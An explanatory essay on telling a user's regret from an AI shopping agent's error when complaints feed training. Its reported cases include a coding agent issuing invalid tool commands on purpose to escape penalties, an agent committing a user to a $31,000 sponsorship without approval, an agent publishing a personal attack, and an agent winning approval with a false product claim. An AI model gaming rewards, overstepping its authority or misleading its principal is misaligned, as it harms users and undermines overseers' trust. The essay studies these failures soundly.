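# Telling a User's Regret from an AI Agent's Error When Learning from Complaints

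## Complaints as training data

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for someone, such as booking travel, editing code or buying things. The person whose instructions it follows is its principal. Companies train and evaluate agents partly on complaints, which here means any negative signal the principal sends afterward, such as a thumbs-down click, a refund request, a dispute with a card issuer or an annoyed message. Some complaints report an agent error, meaning that the agent departed from the principal's instructions, or failed to take reasonable care in carrying them out, given what it could have known when it acted. Others express regret, meaning that the principal now wishes they had chosen or instructed differently. Errors often cause regret, but so do bad luck and second thoughts, so an agent that learns from all complaints in the same way will learn to avoid some things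 it did right.

Shopping is a convenient example because the instructions are short and the outcome has a price. In September 2026 Mastercard launched a payment option that lets people give an agent a virtual card to buy things without checking in before each purchase, as Sataua reported in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026). Sataua also cites a survey in which only 7% of American and British fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy without their approval under predefined conditions. Visa's chief executive likewise sees people adopting AI for shopping but not yet for payment, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

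Suppose a user tells an agent: "Buy noise-cancelling headphones under $200, delivered by Friday." The agent buys a pair and the user complains. The complaint could be any of these:

- **A.** The pair cost $230.
- **B.** The pair met all the terms, but the price fell by $60 the next day.
- **C.** The pair met all the terms, but the user would now rather have the money.
- **D.** The headphones are heavy. The user never mentioned weight.
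- **E.** The agent told the user that the battery lasts 40 hours, where the listing said 20, and the user approved the purchase.
- **F.** The instruction was instead "get the best ones", and the user disagrees with the choice.

The agent plainly erred in A. It also erred in E, despite the approval, because the approval rested on a false statement. It did nothing wrong in B or C. D and F are harder to classify. In D, weight was an unstated preference, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a careful shopper would have asked about it. In F, the user left the meaning of "best" to the agent and then objected to the agent's choice.

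All six users might click the same thumbs-down button.

### What a complaint costs, and when it arrives

| Signal | What the user has to do | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Click or long-press on a reply | Usually soon after the reply |
| Correction or critical message | Type a sentence, often one the user needed to type anyway | In the next turn, or on returning to the task |
| Refund request | Contact the seller and usually send the goods back | After delivery |
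| Card dispute | Make a case to the bank | After the charge, possibly weeks later |

Explicit ratings make users interrupt what they are doing, as Wang, Yang and colleagues point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), and most users don't bother. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's AI chatbot receive a heart reaction. Hearts are praise, so the rate for complaints may differ, but the order of magnitude gives some idea of how few messages get rated. Ratings also tend to come late in a task. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and react to the final concrete answer.

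Messages take less extra effort from the user, since someone who wants the problem fixed has to describe it anyway, but they need interpretation. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) labelled 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, a public chatbot, as good or bad based on whether the user answered, at what length and in what mood. *WildReward* (2026) uses a graded rubric for the same purpose. A reply scores 4 if the user builds on it with evident enthusiasm and 3 if the user says "Okay, next question", but in the second case the grader may also look at the reply itself and lower the score to 1 if it is poor. That option matters here because it lets a judgement of the work override a reading of the user's mood.

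Refunds and disputes take the most effort, but they are not necessarily stronger evidence of agent error, because effort reflects how much the user minds, and a user can mind a $60 price drop a great deal. The meaning of a dispute also depends on the card. Credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds to dispute an agent's purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), and a bank may see what the agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. To such a bank, A and B both look like a customer who dislikes an ordinary charge. Mastercard told Fortune that Verifiable Intent, the record it has built of what the cardholder authorised, could help to resolve disputes. When asked who would bear the loss if an agent strays from its instructions, the company pointed back to the record and named no one, Sataua reports.

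Timing affects what a complaint can be about. The user can object to the $230 at checkout, but to the weight only once the parcel arrives, and to the price drop only the next day. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. Feedback now arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect feedback to become rarer but "crisper" as tasks lengthen, because the user will be judging a complete outcome. This seems right for code, where the outcome depends mostly on the agent's work, but the outcome of a purchase also depends on what the market does afterwards.

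### From a click to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way of turning such signals into behaviour. In the version relevant here, engineers train a reward model, a second AI model that scores the agent's outputs, and then adjust the agent to score well. Han and colleagues document the whole process, which starts from a single yes/no reaction and runs roughly as follows.

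1. **Collect labelled examples.** Each example holds up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest request, the response, and a label: 1 if the user left a heart, 0 if not. The team used a million examples and oversampled the hearts until they made up 10%.
2. **Train the reward model.** The team took a small language model and replaced its output layer with one that gives a single probability, p, that the response earns a heart. Training adjusts the model to reduce its prediction error on the labels.
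3. **Let the reward model judge new responses.** The chatbot writes four responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the winner becomes the example towards which training nudges the chatbot. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point.
4. **Repeat.** The team ran on the order of 10,000 such steps, mixing in separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

The prediction error in step 2 for one example is −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)], where s is the label and p is the model's predicted chance that the purchase passes without complaint. For the headphones, s is 1 if the user doesn't complain and 0 if the user does. If the model predicted a 0.9 chance of no complaint and the user complained, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. If the predicted chance had been 0.2, the loss would have been about 0.22. Training on the complaint lowers the score by the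 same amount whether the user was overcharged or merely unlucky, because the formula doesn't include the reason for the complaint.

Over many examples, this loss is lowest when the model predicts the share of similar cases labelled 1. If one in ten users who got what they ordered complains because the item went on sale the next day, the best available score for a correct purchase is 0.9. The model cannot predict which purchases will draw these complaints, because its inputs don't include the next day's price. It can only lower the score for features those purchases tend to share, such as a retailer that often cuts prices, and the agent then learns to avoid that retailer.

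*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons to train a separate reward model to score the agent's behaviour. Engineers can train it with ordinary supervised learning and test it in isolation. The agent can also learn from episodes that nobody labelled, which matters a lot when users react to one message in a thousand. The drawback is that the reward model extends any mistake in the few labels to everything else it scores.

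Rewarding hearts strongly affects how a chatbot behaves. In a live test by Han and colleagues, with at least a million prompts per version, giving the heart reward a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness scores by 4%. Tripling the weight raised the rate of hearts by 28% and lowered helpfulness scores by 16%. Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, and the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. A shopping agent that asked fewer questions would be less likely to find out that its user dislikes heavy headphones.

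Companies differ in how directly they use these signals. Cursor feeds user reactions directly into training and can ship a new version of Composer every five hours. Nie and colleagues built yes/no classifiers for most of the signals they explored, including thumbs-down and written feedback, and concluded that the classifiers were unsuitable as a direct reward. They kept two classifiers, one for thumbs-up and one for continuing the conversation within ten minutes, and used them only to help choose training examples.

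### Single ratings and comparisons

Much of the research on human feedback uses comparisons instead. A paid annotator picks the better of two responses to the same request, and the reward model learns to give that response the higher score. The difficulty of the request and the annotator's mood therefore affect both responses equally. A single rating, such as a thumbs-down on the headphones, has no such baseline, so it doesn't show what the user would have liked better or whether any pair would have pleased them.

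Products collect single ratings because clicks and likes come naturally from use, while a comparison requires users to weigh several responses explicitly (Pan, Yang and colleagues, *CleanRM*, 2026). Chat services can still occasionally show two answers side by side, but an agent that acts in the world would have to carry out both actions, such as buying and delivering two pairs of headphones, before asking which went better.

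### The same signals as a yardstick

Companies also count complaints to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. The usual method is an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one of the two versions and compares the results. Jackson and colleagues report that a new Composer drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages than its predecessor. A reward model can also estimate users' reactions before launch. Han and colleagues scored ten versions of their chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between those scores and the hearts that live users later gave. They suggest blocking the release of any version that scores badly.

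Random assignment handles bad luck fairly well. Price cuts affect both groups of shoppers about equally, so type B complaints add a similar number to each group and mostly cancel out when the groups are compared. Regret that the agent did not cause is therefore less of a problem in evaluation than in training, where each complaint carries a label. But an A/B test misses errors that users don't notice, and a version of the agent that talks users out of complaining will look like an improvement.

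Using the same signal to train a model and to check the result weakens the check further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using thumbs data both as a reward and as a measure in A/B tests for the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew within days. OpenAI still calls the signal often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Something did go wrong in B, but not in the agent's work.

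### Errors and complaints

Whether the agent erred and whether the user complained are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| | The user complains | The user does not complain |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent erred** | The label is right: A, and E as described | The label is wrong, and training rewards an error nobody reported: E, if the user never times the battery |
| **The agent did not err** | The label is wrong, and training penalises correct work: B and C | The label is right: an ordinary good purchase |

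D and F can go in either row, depending on how much care one expects of the agent.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases and errs in 50. Users report 20 of the errors, and they also complain about 38 (4%) of the 950 correct purchases. The complaint record matches the truth in 932 of the 1,000 cases, but 38 of the 58 complaints, about two thirds, concern correct purchases, and 30 of the 50 errors are recorded as successes. Researchers call the rates of these two mismatches noise ratios.

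Wang and colleagues draw up a similar table for approving signals, such as copying an answer. They sort cases by whether the user liked the response and whether the user was disposed to act. Only users who meet both conditions leave a trace. The other three groups look identical in the log, so a missing copy doesn't prove dislike. When the signal is a complaint, a silent user may be satisfied, or may be dissatisfied but unwilling to make the effort to complain. A silent user may also be satisfied only because they haven't noticed the error, and even a perfectly accurate estimate of satisfaction would not reveal that case.

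Penalising correct work makes an agent avoid it. Han and colleagues found that the heart-trained reward model sometimes marked down correct refusals because users seldom reward a refusal, and filtering the training data barely helped. Composer got no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and Jackson and colleagues had to change the reward to keep it editing. A shopping agent penalised for price drops could likewise learn to keep asking for confirmation until Friday has passed.

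Rewards for unreported errors are harder to detect because no one has flagged the errors. Something similar happened at Cursor, where engineers at first threw out training examples in which the agent, Composer, had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Because these commands drew no penalty, Composer learned to issue them on purpose when it was likely to fail. Users' complaints leave the same kind of gap wherever errors are hard to check. A $230 charge appears on the receipt, but a false battery claim takes days of listening to discover, and until then it has only helped the agent win approval. Training on complaints will therefore tend to correct overcharging well before it corrects false claims.

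## What counts as an agent's error

An agent errs if it departs from its instructions or fails to take reasonable care, given what it could have known. The outcome matters only as evidence of what the agent did.

"Reasonable care" is the vague part. Most of what people would put under it, together with plain disobedience, falls into five kinds of failure, any one of which is enough:

1. The agent broke a term that the user had stated.
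2. It broke a term so obvious that the user had no need to state it.
3. It chose carelessly, given what it knew or could easily have found out.
4. It won the user's approval by misdescribing what it was about to do.
5. It took a large or irreversible step without asking.

This list settles headphone complaints A, B, C and E quickly, but a few changed facts are enough to unsettle some of them again.

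### Stated and implied terms

In A, the user asked for a price under $200 and the agent paid $230. Suppose the product page showed $195, and tax and shipping made up the rest. Most people who set a budget mean the total, so the purchase still broke the user's limit. Whether the agent erred depends on whether it could have worked out the total before paying, and merchants often make that hard. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan et al., 2026) tested whether merchants' websites publish enough for an agent to check a purchase against its instructions. Its automated assessment of 330 merchants with online stores could determine the all-in total at only 18.

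One of their cases is a three-night stay at a resort on a fixed budget. The rate page lists a nightly price that includes a mandatory charge, but it doesn't mention tax, so an agent can read the whole page and still not know whether the stay fits the budget. They don't count this as a failure of the agent, and they are right that it didn't misread the page. Booking anyway would be an error, though, because the agent could have asked the user or looked elsewhere. At this resort it could have declined without knowing the total, because the cancellation rule already disqualified the offer. By the same reasoning, the agent that paid $230 erred if it saw the total at checkout, or if it paid without being able to determine one. If the seller displayed $195 as the final price and then charged $230, the seller erred.

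The instruction "delivered by Friday" raises a similar problem, because the agent chooses the seller and the delivery option but doesn't control the courier. If the seller promised Thursday and the parcel came on Saturday, the user didn't get what they asked for, but the agent did nothing wrong. An instruction about an outcome only makes sense as an instruction to choose something that can be expected to achieve it.

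Implied terms call for more judgement. People ordering headphones don't usually say that the pair should work and go to the right address, but an agent that buys a broken pair for $40 has clearly failed. One workable test is whether nearly anyone giving the same instruction would expect the term, so that the agent needs no special knowledge of this user. Being in working order passes this test. Being light, in D, mostly doesn't, because some buyers care about weight, others would trade lightness for better sound, and the agent has no reason to assume either. If the user had mentioned wanting the headphones for running, though, lightness would be implied. And a pair so heavy that most buyers would return it breaks an implied term whoever the user is, although nobody could say at how many grams the failure begins.

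### Care, honesty and asking first

B shows why the definition refers to what the agent could have known. The agent could not have known that the price would fall by $60 the next day. But suppose a banner on the product page had announced the sale, and an order placed a day later would still have arrived by Friday. Buying at once would then have been careless, even though the purchase, the loss and the complaint would have been the same.

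In F, likewise, "get the best ones" gives the agent discretion, but the agent still has to meet some standard. An agent that compares reviews and picks a highly rated pair has done its job even if the user prefers another brand, but one that takes the first sponsored result without comparing it to others has not. It's less clear how much comparing is enough. A careful human shopper might spend half an hour on it, but an agent can read hundreds of reviews in that time, so human effort may be too low a standard.

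To judge whether an agent made an error, a reviewer needs to know what the agent saw. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that in the resort case, the agent's own record is the only record of the terms on display when it decided. If an agent reports that there was no banner, a reviewer may have nothing to check that against.

Misdescription is in some ways the clearest failure, because it involves a false statement. In *Acting with AI*, a paper on legal liability for harm done by agents, Yao (2026) links such cases to the tort of negligent misrepresentation. The tort has four main elements: someone supplies false information in the course of business for another person's guidance, they fail to take reasonable care over it, the other person justifiably relies on it, and a loss follows. E fits well, since the user approved the purchase relying on the false battery claim.

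If the listing had wrongly given 40 hours, the agent would have repeated a falsehood without being careless, unless it had some reason for doubt. It also matters whether the agent flagged the figure as unconfirmed. Yao draws this distinction when discussing *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The developer may be liable if the interface presented the citations as retrieved documents, but the lawyers carry most of the blame if it labelled them as unverified text and told the lawyers to check a legal database. This is a sensible way to divide a loss between two parties, but a training label doesn't have to divide responsibility. The agent's claim about battery life is still careless and inaccurate even if the user should have checked it.

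Yao proposes that an agent should describe what it plans to do and get explicit confirmation before any step that is irreversible, affects third parties, is financially material or has legal consequences. What counts as financially material varies between users. A non-refundable $195 purchase is trivial to one user and a week's food budget to another, and in the headphone case the user has already agreed to spend that much. Users can also waive the check by knowingly switching to autonomous mode, which Yao would treat as shifting some responsibility to them, provided the waiver is informed, specific and proportionate to the risk.

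### Approving a goal and approving the means

Yao's main example of a missing confirmation comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Before going to sleep, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

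Heyneman had approved the goal of getting into Davos. He had not approved buying a sponsorship as the means. To sort such cases, Yao suggests that courts look at the specific step that did the harm and put four questions to the log, the timestamped record of the user's messages and the agent's actions:

- Did the person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of logged subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
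- Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
- Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation?

The sponsorship served the goal, but the agent pursued that goal in an unapproved way. Yao contrasts this with an agent that adopts a new goal. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack after the project rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about the work. Yao analyses the episode in stages: the delegation was lawful, the attack drifted away from the assigned goal, and publishing it without review was a further failure. Analysing by stages suits training data because a complaint covers the whole task, while an error usually belongs to one step. A reviewer who can find that step can penalise it alone.

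The same four questions apply to smaller cases. Suppose the shopping agent opens a store credit account in the user's name to get $30 off the headphones. The pair costs less than $200 and arrives on time, and the account was a means to the user's goal. But the account has legal consequences, and the agent opened it without confirmation. The user may be delighted with the price and learn about the account only months later. The four questions reveal nothing wrong in B or C.

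The question about permissions is the weakest of the four, since people often give agents broad access without thinking about what it allows. An agent that could send messages and accept terms technically had permission to commit Heyneman to the sponsorship. Yao concedes that ordinary language about the scope of a task can support either answer here, and relies on the judgement that a general request to arrange access to an event shouldn't authorise a five-figure commitment. Few people would disagree when the amount is $31,000, but many would expect the agent to go ahead and pay a registration fee of 80 francs.

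### The duties of a human agent

The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, gives a fuller list of their duties. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, takes five duties from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law, and turns each into events that a program can find in a log. The resulting test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has AI agents negotiate refunds, bills, deposits and sales for a simulated person.

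| Duty | What it asks of the agent | What the program looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act for the principal's benefit | A deal worse than the principal's current limit |
| Obedience | Stay within the authority granted | A deal in the "ask me first" range, or a protected document shared, without approval |
| Confidentiality | Keep the principal's secrets | A private fact, a weakness such as a deadline, or the principal's limit in text sent to the other side |
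| Candour | Make no false claims | A request that the principal approve an amount the other side hasn't offered |
| Diligence | Pursue the remedies available | Whether the agent escalates when an institution stonewalls |

The five kinds of failure above leave out breaches of confidentiality, unless those count as failures of reasonable care. If a shopping agent haggling over the headphones tells the seller that its user can go up to $200, the price will probably end up close to $200. The purchase meets every term and the user has no reason to complain. Liu tested the effect of such a remark by running the same scripted agent with and without one sentence revealing its limit. The agent captured on average 70% of the gain available above the limit without the sentence and none with it, because the scripted opponent always offers exactly the limit once it has been told. Liu acknowledges that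 current AI opponents tend to be less harsh, but revealing the limit clearly still hurts the user.

The test for obedience separates error from outcome. Each simulated principal sets two thresholds. Someone selling a bicycle might let the agent accept any offer of $500 or more, forbid anything under $425, and want to be asked about offers in between. Accepting $450 without asking is a breach, even though the seller would get the same money if the agent asked first and then correctly accepted. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightens the limit partway through, and a deal that satisfies only the old limit counts as a breach. The new limit is an instruction if it reaches the agent before it acts, but a principal who thinks of it only after the deal has had a change of mind, which is regret. In another 10% of situations, no acceptable deal exists, so the agent should walk away, however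 much the principal wanted a sale.

Liu tested 17 models on 1,435 scenarios. An agent achieved "faithful success" if it reached the correct outcome without breaching loyalty, obedience or confidentiality, and the rate ranged from 6% to 75% across models. The models breached at least one duty in 48% of the deals they closed. These rates may not apply to the strongest agents on sale, because Liu tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran those with an extended reasoning mode with it turned off or set low. The models ranked in much the same order by deal rate as by faithful success. But users see and reward closed deals, and in this test a closed deal was weak evidence that the agent had behaved properly in that particular case.

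The checks are mechanical, but someone still has to define what they detect. After reading early test episodes, Liu narrowed two definitions that were flagging innocent behaviour, such as repeating an offer that equalled the principal's limit. Liu also stopped counting it as a breach when an agent revealed the price it would accept automatically. Under the original definitions, faithful success would be up to 5.9 percentage points lower for a given model, and the ranking would barely change. When an institution stonewalls, its representative claims that the agent has nowhere to escalate, which is always false in the benchmark. An agent that believes the claim looks less diligent on the diligence check, even though it couldn't see that the claim was false. That may still be fair, since trying to escalate would have taken only one turn.

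The benchmark tests candour least thoroughly. The headline score excludes it, and the program detects only misreported offers, so it would miss a false claim about battery life, as in E. Liu has designed a way for a language model to check what agents tell the other side, but didn't use it for the published figures. Prices and thresholds are easy to compare automatically, but statements about products are harder to check, so a benchmark of this kind can miss false ones, as user complaints can.

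### What a card issuer would pay for

Payment companies need a definition that a claims department can apply. American Express has published an outline of one, called Agent Purchase Protection, in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026). To qualify, a claim would have to meet these conditions:

- The customer paid with a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The company has registered the agent, and the agent works with its developer kit.
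- The agent sent American Express the "purchase intent", a record of what the customer wanted, and the customer had authenticated it.
- An eligible agent error occurred. These errors include purchases that deviate from the authenticated intent.
- The customer has first started a return with the merchant, where possible.

American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. It may reject claims that are fraudulent or where the intent is "subjective or non-verifiable", and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples of such intent.

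As of April 2026, the protection was an announced plan with summary terms, although Digital Commerce 360 reported that the company had launched it along with the developer kit. In its own text, the company places the protection "in the future", promises a list of registered agents "soon", and leaves the full terms and conditions for later. A claim requires a registered agent, and the specifications for registering one were still under development.

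Luke Gebb, American Express's head of innovation, gave Digital Commerce 360 the example of a customer who asks for green shoes and gets a non-refundable red pair. Neither the customer nor the merchant is at fault, so American Express would absorb the cost. Colour is easy to check, but in another of Gebb's examples, a customer asks for supplies for a three-year-old's unicorn-themed birthday party and the agent fills a cart with ten items. If nine of them have unicorns and the paper plates are plain white, it is hard to say whether the purchase deviates from what the customer intended.

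In the headphones example, the outline covers A if the price limit is part of the authenticated intent. It doesn't cover B or C, where the purchase matched the intent, or D, because the intent didn't include weight. E is harder to classify. The customer authenticated a request for noise-cancelling headphones under $200 by Friday, and that is what arrived. The false battery claim came later, in conversation, so the purchase doesn't deviate from the intent unless the agent also wrote "40-hour battery" into it. The word "include" leaves the company room to cover such a case under another heading, but the summary terms don't mention misdescription.

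F falls under the exclusion for subjective terms, where the insurer's definition differs from the definition of error. An insurer has good reason to avoid arguing with customers about which headphones are best, but an agent asked for the best pair can still choose carelessly, for example by buying one with terrible reviews. Anyone who used rejected claims as training labels would record "too hard to verify" as "no error". They could also record regret as error, because refunds for agent errors give customers who have second thoughts a reason to blame the agent.

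### How the Agent Payments Protocol records intent

American Express's scheme depends on recorded intent, which is a record of what the principal asked for and approved, made before the agent acts. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, is an open standard for making such records. It is built around mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it.

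Version 0.2 has two modes. When the user is present, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a sequence that runs as follows.

1. The agent assembles a cart with the merchant, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates for this purchase.
3. A "trusted surface" displays them to the user. This is a screen that runs on conventional code, because the protocol's rules exclude language models from the role.
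4. The user authenticates, for example with a fingerprint, and consents. The trusted surface signs the mandates and ties them to the checkout with a hash, a short code computed from the checkout's contents that would no longer match if anyone changed them.
5. The user's credential provider, such as a digital wallet, verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the cart and starts the payment.
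6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

In autonomous mode the user approves conditions in advance and then leaves.

1. The user sets a task, and the agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants it to buy.
2. The agent drafts "open" mandates, which list constraints and don't yet name a final purchase.
3. The trusted surface displays them, the user authenticates and consents, and the surface signs. The mandates contain the agent's cryptographic key, which stops anyone else from using them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
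4. The agent finds a purchase that it believes fits, and the merchant signs the checkout.
5. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key and presents them together with the user's open ones.
6. The credential provider checks the payment constraints and the merchant checks the checkout constraints. Either can bring the user back to approve the purchase in person if a constraint remains unresolved.

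Not all of the headphone instruction fits into an open mandate. "Under $200" does, because the protocol defines a constraint on the amount. "By Friday" has no standard constraint, because the protocol defines one for the payment date but not for the delivery date, although developers can define their own. The agent turns "noise-cancelling headphones" into a list of acceptable products, each with an identifier.

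According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent writes the mandates "after it has determined what task the user wishes it to perform", and how it determines this is outside the protocol's scope. The formal record therefore begins after the agent has interpreted the request. If the agent mistakenly lists a pair of headphones without noise cancelling, and the user, who doesn't recognise any of the model numbers, approves the list, the agent's later purchase of that pair will pass every check.

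Version 0.1 of AP2 planned a plain-language field called "Prompt Playback", where the agent would write its understanding of the user's request. A reader could have compared this with the list of products. The sample open mandate in version 0.2 has a product, a merchant, the agent's key and time limits, but no such field. The agent must still repeat its understanding back to the user, but whether anyone can check it later depends on what other records the companies involved keep.

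Under version 0.2, the parties to a dispute can submit mandates and receipts as evidence, and the protocol gives rules for checking that signatures and hashes match, but how an adjudicator should use the evidence is out of scope. Version 0.1 went a little further, with a table of common disputes that distinguished two kinds of "mispick". In one, the agent picks blue shoes when the user wanted red, and the user explicitly approves the final cart containing them. In the other, the agent buys something without the user's approval and violates the signed mandate, for instance by exceeding the budget. The table is introduced as a non-binding outline of how liability could fall, but it lists only the evidence for each case. For an approved mispick, the evidence is the signed cart showing the wrong item, and for an unapproved one, it is the mismatch between the mandate and the cart.

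The agent may have made an error even though the user approved the blue shoes. Who should bear the loss is a separate question. It seems natural for the user to bear it, and a payment network might well decide so. If the agent had written "I could only find blue, is that all right?", the user's approval would have changed the instruction, and buying blue shoes would be correct. If the agent put blue shoes in the cart without comment and the user approved it without noticing, the agent departed from the instruction. The signed cart looks the same in both cases. Similarly, in E, the signed cart shows the model and the price but doesn't have to show what the agent claimed about the battery.

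Version 0.1 also contains an example that resembles F. A user asks for two concert tickets as close to the main stage as possible, for no more than $1,000, and authorises the agent to buy in their absence. The merchant has three kinds of seat that qualify. It may bring the user back to choose, or it may sell the cheapest of the three. A user who ends up at the back of the qualifying area has a reasonable complaint, because "as close as possible" was part of the request. But the protocol lets the merchant decide whether to bring the user back, and the merchant will weigh the risk of an unhappy customer against the risk of losing the sale.

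### Authority to pay and correct performance

The main objection to relying on signed records is that they prove what a person approved, but not that it matched what the person meant. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), which proposes a system for settling whether agents have met their obligations, gives the example of a laptop charger. A user gives an agent a credential from Mastercard's Verifiable Intent that authorises it to buy a replacement charger for up to $60 from a list of approved merchants. The agent buys a charger of the right model from one of these merchants for $45. The signatures are valid, the payment goes through, and the merchant ships what the agent ordered.

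In the RAILS example, an agent buys a 65-watt charger for a user who needed 100 watts. The card network's records show a clean transaction and the merchant's show a completed order, so an ordinary dispute process finds nothing to reverse. Several automated checkers then assess the purchase. One confirms from the credential that the agent had authority to buy. Another compares a third party's product specification with the requirement and reports a failure. A third, a language model, accepts the agent's own report that the "charger matches request", but the system gives this verdict no weight because it rests on the agent's word. The final decision is that the agent stayed within its authority, failed to perform the task, and was at fault.

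A coding example in the same paper has the opposite result. An agent fixes a bug but adds a software library that the instructions prohibited. All the tests pass, and a human reviewer approves the change without noticing the library. RAILS records that the agent completed the task but broke the rules, and withholds $200 of the $1,500 fee to pay for removing the library. A user who cared only about the bug would have no complaint.

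De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan want to keep six questions separate. Authority and performance are the first and third, and the others are what the agent actually did, what caused any failure, what loss resulted, and what should happen to the money. Separating them helps in reading complaints. A user who disputes a card charge is making a request about the money, and may have suffered a loss (as B did, if missing out on a lower price counts as one) without any failure of authority or performance. A thumbs-down may not provide an answer to any of the six questions.

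Both examples are illustrations written by the system's designers, and the charger example depends heavily on the assumption that the 100-watt requirement was recorded. That requirement is not in Mastercard's credential but in a separate RAILS record, which is supposed to translate the user's request into criteria that a machine can check. If the user had asked only for "a new charger" and the translation had missed the wattage, the 65-watt charger would have met every recorded criterion and the system would have found no fault. The agent might still have been careless, since it could have looked up what the laptop needs. RAILS therefore improves on a bare payment credential by checking whether the purchase served its purpose, but someone or something must first identify that purpose correctly, and an agent that misunderstands the request may also help write the criteria.

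To judge an error like this, a reviewer would want the user's original words, the pages the agent read, what it told the user before the purchase, the approval and the receipt. AP2 preserves the approval and the receipt. Yao would require developers, or whoever else controls the recording, to keep a tamper-evident log of prompts, actions, approvals and permissions, and would let courts draw conclusions against them if parts were missing. Even a complete log wouldn't settle D, because both sides already accept what it would confirm, that the user never mentioned weight and the agent never asked.

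## Regret, disappointment and changes of mind

A user can regret a purchase even when the agent bought exactly what a careful shopper would have bought. In the early 1980s, economists found a way to quantify this regret. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, argued that money alone doesn't fully describe a decision's outcome, because a person who learns that another option would have been better also feels a sense of loss. Loomes and Sugden published a similar theory the same year.

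In its simplest form, the value of having chosen X over Y is

m = c(X) + R(c(X) − c(Y)).

Here c(X) is what the outcome of X would be worth to the person if they had received it without choosing it, and c(Y) is what the outcome of Y would have been worth to them in the same circumstances. R measures the feeling produced by the difference between the two. It is zero when they are equal, negative when the rejected option would have been better (regret), and positive when it would have been worse, which Loomes and Sugden call rejoicing.

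In headphone complaint B, the price fell by $60 the day after the purchase. Suppose the pair is worth $250 to the user and costs $180 today. The shop cuts its price overnight about one time in ten, and an order placed tomorrow needs $10 of express delivery to arrive by Friday. The user's gain in dollars, after paying, is then:

| | Price falls (1 in 10) | Price stays (9 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
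| **Buy today** | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| **Wait a day** | 120 | 60 | 66 |

Buying today is better by $4 on average. If the price then falls, the user has 70 but could have had 120 by waiting. If R is half the difference, the purchase now feels as if it were worth 70 − 25 = 45, although the headphones and the bill have not changed. In the other nine cases, it feels slightly better than it is, at 75, but few users write in to say so.

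With this R, a user who foresaw the regret would still want the agent to buy today. That can change if regret grows faster than the shortfall. Suppose a user never rejoices and their regret is the square of the shortfall divided by 25, so that missing out on $10 produces 4 units of regret and missing out on $50 produces 100. After subtracting regret, buying today averages 60 and waiting averages 62.4. This user would rather give up $4 on average than risk missing the sale, which is the kind of trade Bell wanted to explain. Caution in the usual sense would favor buying today, which gives a certain 70, over the gamble of waiting. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, likewise treat aversion to regret and aversion to risk as separate influences on a decision.

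The agent was probably not wrong to buy today for such a user. A strong dread of missing a sale is an unstated preference, like a dislike of heavy headphones, and the instruction contains no hint of it.

### What the user found out, and when

Disappointment compares the outcome with what the person expected, while regret compares it with what another choice would have brought. A person can feel either one without the other. In B, the user expected a working pair for $180 by Friday and got one, so the user feels regret without disappointment. If a snowstorm holds up every delivery in the city until Saturday, the user is disappointed but has nothing to regret, because no other seller would have delivered sooner.

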